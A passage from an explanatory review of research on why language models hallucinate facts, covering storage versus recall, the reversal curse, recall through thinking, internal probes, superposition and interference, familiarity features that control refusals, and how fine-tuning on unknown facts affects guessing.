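Calderon and colleagues tested knowledge both with and without thinking, the text a model produces before its final answer, but they always tested encoding without it. The combined results give five profiles, shown here with the share of facts in each for four of the models.

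| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
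| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. The share of all facts that they had encoded but failed to recall was 26% to 34% without thinking and 11% to 12% with it. About three quarters of GPT-5's failures with thinking, and nearly nine tenths of Gemini 3 Pro's, therefore concerned facts that the model had encoded. Most of these failures were false answers, because the models rarely left a question unanswered. However, the instructions asked only for an answer, which did little to encourage the models to express doubt.

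### Does size improve storage or access?

In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, encoding failures fell from 85% of the facts in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The drop in encoding failures fits the capacity account, though the larger models may also have trained on more text. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more but can't necessarily reach more of what it stores.

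Their own figures suggest that access also improves with size. The larger models had more recall failures partly because they had encoded more facts. The model with 1 billion parameters directly recalled 6% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion. The larger models did better even though the facts they encoded presumably included harder ones. If size helps a model both store facts and recall them, an error that disappears in a larger model could have been a failure of either storage or recall.

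Popularity affects recall more than encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. For a strong model and facts of this kind, most of the difference arises after the model has stored at least something about the fact. Researchers had usually explained poor performance on rare facts by a lack of storage or exposure.

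### Facts that work in one direction

Whether a model can access a fact sometimes depends on the order in which the fact's parts appeared in training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 and other models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the description came before the name in training, the largest GPT-3 model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first in training, the model, given the description, assigned the right name no more probability than a random one.

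The same asymmetry appeared with real people. GPT-4, the strongest model Berglund and colleagues tested, could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the parent's name, it could name the child 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son.

Next-word prediction offers a simple explanation. A sentence that starts with "Uriah Hawthorne" trains the model to predict what follows the name, but not to predict the name from the rest. Changes to training reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80% on a reversed task where the Llama model scored zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, got far better results on reversed questions by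 training on each text forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact.

Newer models have a milder form of the problem. GPT-5 answered both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. But when Calderon and colleagues offered four options to choose from, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. A model with no stored link between Paterson and Love and Money should have trouble with the reverse question in any format. Calderon and colleagues therefore regard the reversal curse as a failure of recall.

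Success on multiple choice suggests that the link is stored, but not that it is stored in both directions. If "Love and Money" is among the options, a model can use the forward link from band to bassist to check whether the bassist is Paterson. Similarly, a printed phone book lists every subscriber's number, so anyone can check whether a number belongs to a particular person, but finding the owner of an unknown number means reading through the whole book. This explanation also fits the results of Berglund and colleagues, whose models had to produce the name without any options. In either case the model holds the fact, so a lack of room can't explain the wrong answer.

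### What thinking brings back

Thinking is cleaner evidence for the access account than the Wikipedia passages are, because a model that thinks before answering draws only on the question and its own parameters. If thinking turns a wrong answer into a consistently right one, the parameters must already have held enough information to produce it.

Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't directly recall. It recovered less than 20% of the facts that a model hadn't encoded. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it narrowed the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

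In the models trained to think, thinking increased the share of questions that a model answered correctly nearly every time. More varied answers could have made at least one of the eight more likely to be right by luck, but greater variety alone wouldn't have made the models consistently correct on more questions. The Gemma models, which Calderon and colleagues had to prompt to reason step by step, gave at least one right answer more often but were less consistent, so their gains may well have been luck.

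A model could also infer an answer from other facts. This is unlikely to explain most of the gains, because each question required only one fact. Models also recovered few of the facts they hadn't encoded, but this is weak evidence for the same conclusion, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated how thinking helps with such simple questions. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of 1,000 questions, with thinking on and with it off. Thinking raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from the SimpleQA test, and from 45.7% to 56.9% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates.

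Part of the gain came from the extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original thinking. Accuracy still reached 26.2% and 55.4%. Using the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered, not just the switch to thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, though, the benefit shrank when the filler was much longer than about 2,000 tokens.

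The content of the thinking also helped, most clearly when the model had up to 100 attempts at each question. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. To test whether related facts were responsible, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's thinking and removed any that gave away the answer. They then supplied the rest to the model with thinking switched off, and it found more right answers than it did with meaningless text of similar length.

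The same mechanism can produce hallucinations, because the related facts the model generates may be false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when a search-based check found every fact in the thinking to be true, compared with 26.4% when it found at least one to be false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the difference was smaller but still present.

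### Answers a model recognizes but doesn't give

A network may also contain traces of an answer that never appears in its output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden knowledge in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. They asked roughly 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. If the right answer never came up, they added it to the sampled answers by hand.

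They then scored every candidate answer in two ways. One used the probability the model gave, either to the answer or to the claim that the answer was true. The other used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the network's internal activity whether an answer is right. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one scored higher.

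For example, they asked Gemma 2 which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The list contained two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked the right one higher in only three of these pairs, while the probe did so in all eight.

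Across the three models, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the best score based on the models' own probabilities, ranging from 14% more for Llama 3 to 57% more for Gemma 2. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Choosing each answer with the probe raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the models had also produced the right answers that Gekhman and colleagues added by hand, accuracy would have reached 32.0%.

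However, recognizing an answer takes less information than producing it. If a book could be by any of 100,000 equally likely authors, producing the right name takes about 16.6 bits, but picking it from a list of 50 takes only about 5.6. A model that had kept about a third of the information could therefore pick the right name from the list but fail to produce it unaided. The hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out* could be a mix of complete facts that the model can't reach and facts that it has stored only in part.

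### How strong is the evidence from Wikipedia passages?

The same difficulty affects the encoding test, because a passage of about 100 words contains many clues. Suppose a thousand bassists are possible answers to a question about a little-known band, so naming the right one takes about 10 bits. If the date, the city and the other musicians narrow the field to eight, a model needs only 3 bits beyond what the passage supplies. The passage was probably also in the model's training data, and Carlini and colleagues found that longer prompts bring out more memorized text.

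A model short of storage may keep only part of a fact. It could then complete the fact when the context supplies the rest, but not when it gets a question without that context. Calderon and colleagues would count this as a recall failure, though the cause would be limited storage. They found that Gemini 3 Pro usually encoded rare facts but often couldn't recall them, as one would expect if it had stored them in less detail.

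Apart from a few lucky guesses or inferences, the facts that models recovered by thinking must have been stored in full. These make up 15% of all the facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 22% for GPT-5. The 11% to 12% that thinking didn't recover could be either out of reach or incomplete.

Knowledge is also defined much more strictly than encoding. A model needs to succeed on only one of two tasks to count as encoding a fact, but must answer all four questions correctly to count as knowing it. If a model had a 90% chance of success on each task or question, with or without the passage, and the results were independent, it would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%. Real results are not fully independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but some of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions.

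The reverse questions account for much of the rest. GPT-5 failed the four-question test on about 35% of the facts it had encoded, but it failed the direct questions on only 17%. The encoding tasks ask for the same answer as the direct questions, in this case the bassist. They don't test whether a model can get from the bassist to the band, so failing a reverse question after passing an encoding task doesn't show that the model has lost access to knowledge it had demonstrated.

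Calderon and colleagues checked whether their conclusions depend on the 50% threshold. Even when they required a grade above 99%, the strongest models encoded nearly all the facts and still needed thinking to know more than 10% of them. Lucky answers are therefore unlikely to explain the high encoding rates. But the stricter threshold doesn't remove the clues in the passages or the difference between passing one task and passing four.

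### Why the same models fail on obscure facts

Near-complete storage of these facts seems to conflict with Li's low scores on obscure questions. GPT-5 encoded 95% of the Wikipedia facts but scored only 43.9% on the second most obscure of Li's seven tiers of questions. In the most obscure tier, the best models scored 22% to 28% and the median model about 8%, some of it by guessing. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash encoded 91% of the Wikipedia facts but scored only 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified, even with thinking.

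Most of the conflict arises because the tests contain different kinds of facts. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could also study small models, and took them from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Their rare facts come from the least-viewed fifth of these articles, but each still concerns something with its own Wikipedia page. In Li's most obscure tier, many questions are about computer scientists with a median of 325 citations.

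Li also found that a fact can be obscure even if its subject isn't. For entities with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models supplied the name 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time. Towns were especially difficult. Li's explanation is that a town's name appears in many texts about weather, sport and transport, while its founding date may appear only in the history section of its page. Recall depends on how many documents state the particular fact, and many documents probably state the facts found in a page's opening paragraphs.

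The capacity account predicts the same combination of results. A model that stores the most frequent facts first should hold nearly all the prominent ones and few of the obscure ones. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even 7 billion parameters could hold the knowledge in English Wikipedia, so a far larger model should have room for most of it. The results of Calderon and colleagues show that a shortage of storage explains few of the strongest models' errors about facts in Wikipedia, but they provide little evidence about more obscure facts.

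Li's comparison of models with and without thinking provides some evidence on whether missing facts are absent or only out of reach. Across 30 pairs, thinking raised the score in 18, with an average change of 2.3 points. The gains were largest in the third and fourth tiers and vanished in the seventh. Li concludes that thinking helps a model retrieve knowledge but can't create knowledge it hasn't stored. On this reading, most of the facts in the seventh tier are absent from the models rather than just out of reach.

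But the limit varies between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by 17.3 points overall with thinking, and its accuracy in the sixth tier rose from 16.5% to 46.4%. It must have stored many facts in that tier that it couldn't produce directly, so a low score without thinking is poor evidence that obscure facts are absent from a model.

Refusals make the average harder to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11 points lower with thinking, and Li suggests that several of the declines occurred because thinking made models more cautious. Since a refusal scores zero, this could hide some improvement in recall, including in the seventh tier. A model that fails to recover a fact by thinking may also still have it stored. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to detect some answers that the models never produced, although those models were small and answered without thinking.

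A more direct test would apply the encoding tasks to Li's hardest questions. Researchers could give a model a passage about a little-cited computer scientist that stops just before the title of a paper, and see whether the model supplies the title. If models failed even with the passage as a clue, the facts would very probably be absent. If they succeeded, researchers would still have to rule out that the passage had made the title easy to guess.

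## Do hallucinations come from faults in how facts are represented?

A model may store a fact, or most of one, and still get it wrong while computing an answer. During this computation, the network produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which represent what the text is about. According to the representation account, hallucinations occur because these representations interfere with one another or because an internal signal of whether the model knows the answer is wrong.

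### Overlapping directions

A feature is a property that a network represents, such as "written in French". In the simplest picture, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the activations at any moment are the sum of the directions of the features present. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

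To find out whether a feature is present, a later part of the network can measure how far the activations point in that feature's direction. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation*, write the result as

reading of feature i = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ (fᵢ · fⱼ),

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i, the sum runs over all other features j, and fᵢ · fⱼ is the overlap of two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The sum is the interference.

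Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, and the overlap is negative as often as positive. One overlap of this size does no harm, but many can add up. With k other features present at full strength, the interference is typically about 0.03 × √k, which is 0.1 for ten features and 0.3 for a hundred.

Suppose that a network has 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and treats a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5. With ten features present, only about one input in 70 would produce any false readings. With a hundred present, the network would treat about 2,800 absent features as present. Superposition therefore works as long as few features occur together, which is usually the case in varied text. If two unrelated features each occur in one passage in 1,000, they occur together in one passage in a million.

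According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the network can also use a nonlinear step to suppress small, rare interference in the readings, though this weakens the true signals a little.

### How overlap could produce a false birthday

A simple memory shows how overlap could affect stored facts. The memory is a table with 1,000 rows and a column for each of 365 dates. Each person has a random direction in 1,000 dimensions, given by 1,000 numbers. Storing a birthday adds those numbers to the column for that date. Looking it up compares the person's direction with every column and returns the date whose column overlaps with it most.

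The right date scores about 1 because its column contains the person's own direction. The other dates' columns contain only other people's directions, whose small overlaps with this person's direction add up to a positive or negative score. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, the table performs roughly as follows.

| Birthdays stored | Typical score of the right date | Typical score of the best wrong date | Lookups that give the right date |
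|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.3 | Nearly all |
| 20,000 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 89% |
| 50,000 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 41% |

When a person's birthday is not in the table, their highest-scoring date scores about as high as the highest-scoring wrong date for someone whose birthday is stored. With 5,000 birthdays stored, that score is low enough that a system could recognize that the birthday is missing and decline to answer, but with 50,000 it is as high as a real birthday's score. Guo and Li's tester also gives some falsehoods the same score as facts, although they argue from a limit on bits and don't mention directions.

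In this table, a false date comes from many tiny overlaps with people born on that day. But real networks don't use random directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia text. When the networks compressed each list to 200 numbers, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker at 800 numbers, but penalizing large parameters during training brought them back.

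The overlap between related words was useful because "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", which often occurs in the same text. Overlap can also help with facts that related things share. If a model hasn't stored where a Norwegian painter was born, it can reasonably guess from the birthplaces of other Norwegian painters. For random facts such as birthdays, overlap only adds noise, because other painters' birthdays don't help predict this one's.

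Clustering also suggests how a model could assign one person's attribute to another. Suppose the codes for two painters overlap by 0.5. A question about the first painter then also retrieves the second painter's birthplace, at half strength. If the first painter's own birthplace is stored at full strength, it is the stronger candidate. If it is missing or faint, the second painter's birthplace may be the strongest candidate. On this picture, a gap in the model's knowledge makes an error possible, and interference determines which false answer the model gives.

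### Dimensions or bits?

Interference is a kind of capacity limit, but it comes from a shortage of dimensions rather than parameters. Parameters store all of a model's knowledge, while activations carry only what matters for the text at hand. In principle, a model could have parameters to spare and still confuse two people because its activations had too few dimensions to keep them apart. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that researchers call capacity, one of which is the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself. In the example of 50,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, that fraction is about a fiftieth.

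The two limits are hard to separate in practice, because a wider network also has more parameters. In the birthday table, 50,000 dates take up about 425,000 bits and the table has 365,000 numbers, so it fails at 1.2 bits per number. A table that used the same numbers more efficiently could do better, since simple addition does not cancel the overlaps. Interference may therefore be how a shortage of bits shows up inside a network, and not a separate cause of error. In the biography experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, wide and narrow models with the same number of parameters stored about the same amount. This offers some support for that reading, since the result would be surprising if dimensions alone set the limit.

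### Does interference cause false answers in real models?

Researchers have only recently begun to measure the harm that interference does in trained language models. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson wrote in August 2026 that until then they had no trained transformer in which they could identify specific interference weights and link them to performance. They use the term for irrelevant or harmful connections that exist only because a model's features share too few dimensions. They trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how strongly it affects the output and whether it helps or harms. The scores measure the effect on text prediction in general and do not yet show that a particular overlap caused a particular false answer.

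Chen and colleagues apply the idea to another failure, the loss of general abilities after developers fine-tune a model on a narrow task. Pretraining text is varied, so most features rarely occur together, and training keeps their directions nearly at right angles. In narrow training data, the same few features constantly occur together, and according to the theory, training merges their directions. On general text, activating one of these features then also activates the others, and the wrong next word can score higher than the right one. Chen and colleagues used the theory to design a training loss that limits such shifts. Across three model families and 14 tasks, it preserved general abilities better than existing methods.

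The theory might also explain why Zucchet and colleagues' models forgot facts about people they had already learned when fine-tuned on new people. But neither experiment tested this, and a better training loss can work for reasons its designers didn't expect. A direct test would change how much two people's codes overlap inside a model and check whether answers about one person began to include details about the other.

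### Popular facts that crowd out rare ones

Interference between two facts need not be equal in both directions. A popular fact may override a rare one that resembles it, an effect known as knowledge overshadowing. In a 2025 paper on the subject, Yuji Zhang and colleagues reported a regular pattern, which Li summarizes as a hallucination rate that rises log-linearly with the popularity of knowledge. As a formula, this is

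hallucination rate ≈ a + b × log₁₀(popularity),

with a and b fitted to the data. If making the dominant fact ten times more popular added five percentage points to the error rate, making it a hundred times more popular would add ten.

Popular facts also displace rare ones in the knapsack argument, but there the rare fact is never stored. In overshadowing, the parameters may contain the rare fact, but the popular one overrides it when the model generates an answer. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by repeating the popular fact more often in training while keeping the number of exposures to the rare fact fixed. Repeating a fact that the model already holds takes little extra storage, so errors on the rare fact should change little if a shortage of storage is the only cause, but increase if overshadowing contributes.

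Some of Li's results on obscure computer scientists look like overshadowing. After controlling for citations, models recognized 22.6% of researchers with common East Asian names and 44.6% of those with distinctive names. They recognized Eric Mitchell, the lead author of a widely used training method, only 57% of the time, and Li notes that most web pages about people named Eric Mitchell concern a film director and other professionals. A shared name is a special case, though, because the name alone doesn't identify the person. Other differences between the groups could also explain part of the gap, and a model that fails to recognize someone may admit ignorance instead of making something up.

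### Wrong answers that sibling models share

If a false answer comes from how a particular network encodes facts, two networks with the same parameters should give the same false answer. Li tested this with 400 questions from the fifth and sixth of the seven tiers of obscurity. For each pair of models, Li calculated the share of questions both had answered falsely on which they gave the same answer.

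GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the questions they both got wrong. Sibling models, which share most or all of their parameters, typically agreed on 30% to 55% of their shared failures. Among pairs of models from different developers with at least ten shared failures, the median was 0 and the average 2%. Successive versions from one developer often agreed no more than models from different developers. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 gave no identical wrong answers in 15 shared failures, which suggests to Li that Anthropic retrained the model between the two versions.

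There are exceptions. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 agreed with four models from other developers on 36% to 50% of shared failures, and Li suspects it learned from text generated by other models. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 agreed on 38% of 21 failures, and the reason is unclear. Many of the comparisons use a few dozen questions or fewer.

The agreement between sibling models shows that these errors are stable properties of a model's parameters, but not that the models were confident. Li had every model give its most probable answer, so two near-identical models would pick the same founding year even if they rated it only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

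The lack of agreement between independent models' false answers is more informative. The models learn from much the same web text, so they would often repeat the same errors if those errors came from the text. They would also agree more often if the same popular facts were overshadowing the same rare ones. Neither cause seems to explain most false answers about obscure facts.

Random overlaps between directions would explain the pattern, because the directions differ from one training run to the next. False positives like those of a Bloom filter would also explain it, since two filters with different hash functions accept different false items. Guesses about facts the models never stored would explain it too. The pattern therefore fits the capacity, coverage and interference explanations about equally well.

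### Are networks as tangled as superposition implies?

Researchers took up superposition partly to explain why single neurons, the basic units of a network, seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued, as a working hypothesis, that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who wrote it and works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of networks, was one of those researchers.

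The essay's main evidence about language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audit treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to mix topics expanded from one topic to the next. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

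Cammarata compared image models of one design across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small ones covered broader categories but didn't combine unrelated things. For example, a small model had one neuron for cars in general where a larger model had several for different kinds of car. If language models save space on facts in the same way, a model with too little storage should confuse similar people and places, but rarely unrelated ones.

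In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact is spread over relevant neurons rather than hidden among unrelated facts.

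Other researchers are less convinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, reports that only a small share of neurons matters for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons a model must keep active to predict almost as well as before. The share of neurons required fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold.

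Facts could interfere with each other even if every neuron were perfectly clean. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, which all write their results into the same 4,096 dimensions. Turner and colleagues make the same point about features in general: however clear each feature is by itself, the network has to pass them all through a space with fewer dimensions than features. The new findings weaken the case that networks mix unrelated concepts at random, but leave open whether closely related concepts, such as two painters from the same town, interfere with each other.

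### An internal sign of familiarity

Interference might explain which false answer a model gives, but not why it answers at all. That depends partly on whether the model has any internal sign that it lacks the fact. A record of which names are familiar would take little storage. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that models have something like this record.

"Do I Know This Entity?" studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and later Llama 3.1 8B. The models were asked for details about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The study used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. It then searched for directions that were active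 on known names but not unknown ones, and the reverse.

The models have features for known names and features for unknown names, and the best ones worked for all four types of entity. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active on "LeBron James" and *12 Angry Men*, and another was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film *20 Angry Men*. The features separated known from unknown names best from the middle layers onwards. The feature for unknown names was also more often active on songs released after the models' training data ended.

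Shi and colleagues warn that a sparse autoencoder can score well on common tests even if its directions have barely moved from their random starting values. Evidence that changing a feature alters the model's behaviour is therefore worth more than a neat description of it. Ferrando and colleagues made such changes in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, then asked it 100 questions about unknown entities of each type:

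- Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every question. It could also make the model refuse to answer about a famous player.
- Altering the parameters so that no part of the network could write in the "unknown" direction greatly reduced refusals.
- Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, though it did lead the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

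The features came from the model before post-training, yet they controlled refusals after it. Post-training apparently connected an existing signal of familiarity to the new behavior of refusing to answer.

The "unknown" feature also affects how a model retrieves facts. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from one token to another, retrieve the attributes of a named entity. These heads pay less attention to unknown names than to known ones. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature on a known name, attention to that name fell. If the feature activated on a known name by mistake, it could therefore keep the model from retrieving a fact it has stored, as the access account describes.

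These interventions were about twice as large as the activations they changed, so they show that the features can control refusals, but not that ordinary variation in them often does. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. Gemma leaned towards "yes" when asked directly whether it knew an unknown entity, even without intervention, and strengthening the features changed this answer only modestly. Because models store most about famous entities, the features may track how common a name is more closely than how much the model has stored about it.

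### Familiar names and missing facts

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model refuses to answer by default, but features that are active on known entities suppress the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that many hallucinations occur when this suppression misfires. In these cases, a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model lacks the particular fact and produces something plausible instead.

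Claude seems to answer when the sign of familiarity is present, while Gemma seems to depend more on the sign of unfamiliarity. Strengthening that sign in Gemma produced near-total refusal, but strengthening the sign of familiarity changed little. Both arrangements lead to the same kind of mistake, because the signs reflect whether the name is familiar, not whether the model knows the fact. They also don't depend on the stored answer being right. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a follow-up in languages other than English, the smaller Gemma model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic, and the same kind of intervention works on that false answer.

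If misfires are common, false answers should be most frequent for little-known details of well-known subjects. Li's results partly fit this prediction. Models recalled the names of the most prominent subjects more often than those of moderately prominent ones, but recalled the founding years about six percentage points less often. However, only 39 questions concerned the most prominent group. Models also gave false answers to 37% to 47% of questions about years, compared with less than 1% for capitals.

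Li's simpler explanation is that the rate is high for years because any four-digit number looks plausible, so a model can always produce an answer. To test the misfire explanation, researchers would need to ask about facts the model lacks and compare how often it invents an answer or declines for familiar and unfamiliar names.

A better safeguard would detect uncertainty about the particular question. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal in an earlier Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, using only questions that the model answered. One feature, which is also active on text about undisclosed or unexplained matters, tended to be stronger just before wrong answers. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the feature was stronger before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The model therefore carried some information about its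 likely errors before it began these answers.

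## Why does a model that lacks a fact answer anyway?

If a model has some information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong, it could use that information to decline. According to the training account, it often answers instead because of post-training. Post-training could teach it to decline, but may teach it to keep answering, because the example answers may contain facts the model doesn't have and the tests developers use may reward a guess over an admission of ignorance.

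### Training answers that the model doesn't know

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described how fine-tuning can teach a model to answer when it lacks a fact. According to a report in The Decoder, he pictured a pretrained model as a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching the model what to do with them. If a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "sci-fi", a model that has stored this fact learns to output what it has stored. If another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo", a model that lacks this fact learns to produce a film title even though it doesn't know the right one.

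The people who write such examples usually can't tell which facts the model has stored. Schulman expected the problem to be worse when developers train a small model on a larger model's answers, since the larger model knows more. He proposed including examples that express doubt, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to express it.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked a pretrained model each question many times and sorted the facts into four groups, from "highly known", which it always got right, to "unknown", which it never got right. They then fine-tuned it on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the others, and its errors on other facts increased roughly linearly with the number of unknown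 facts it learned.

A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of highly known test questions correctly if training stopped early, at the model's best point. If training continued until the model had learned the fine-tuning examples, it answered 55.8% correctly. Early stopping works because a model learns the question-and-answer format well before it learns the new facts.

### Guessing or forgetting?

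These errors concern facts the model used to get right, so they could come from damaged knowledge rather than a habit of guessing. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to separate these two explanations. They fine-tuned open models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts the models had known before fine-tuning. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts in its training set. When that set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed high.

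Kaplan and colleagues then taught the model the countries of invented places, some with names that resembled those of real cities, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others with codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, the name-like ones lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes lowered it by no more than 4. If fine-tuning simply taught the model to answer regardless of what it knew, both kinds should have done equal harm. If the new facts used up storage, the harm should have grown with their number, whatever the places were called. At 10,000 places, names with some parts replaced by code did intermediate harm, and the harm increased with the overlap between the model's representations of the invented places and of real cities.

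This is good evidence that interference, the mechanism in the representation account, causes this kind of forgetting. It is weaker evidence against the other two explanations. The model was never close to full. Picking one of about 200 countries takes 7.6 bits, so a million such facts take about 8 million bits, while 1.5 billion parameters could hold 3 billion at 2 bits each. The test also used only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, so it couldn't detect whether the model had started answering questions it had never known the answers to, which was Schulman's concern.

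Kaplan and colleagues reduced the forgetting to about 2 points by penalizing the model for drifting from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. According to *PRISM* (2026), Ghosal and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can also weaken a model's use of cues about the particular subject. The model then gives a generic, plausible answer even when it has stored the right one.

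Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, came closer to testing Schulman's claim. They took example answers written by volunteers, split them into single claims, and questioned the pretrained model Qwen 3 4B to see whether it could consistently recall each one. They then built three training sets with the same prompts, the same number of answers (1,777) and the same number of refusals (302). The sets were meant to differ only in the share of known claims among the factual claims in the answers. After training a model on each set, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages and checked the claims against those pages.

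| Known claims in training answers | People the model declined to describe | Claims that Wikipedia supported | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
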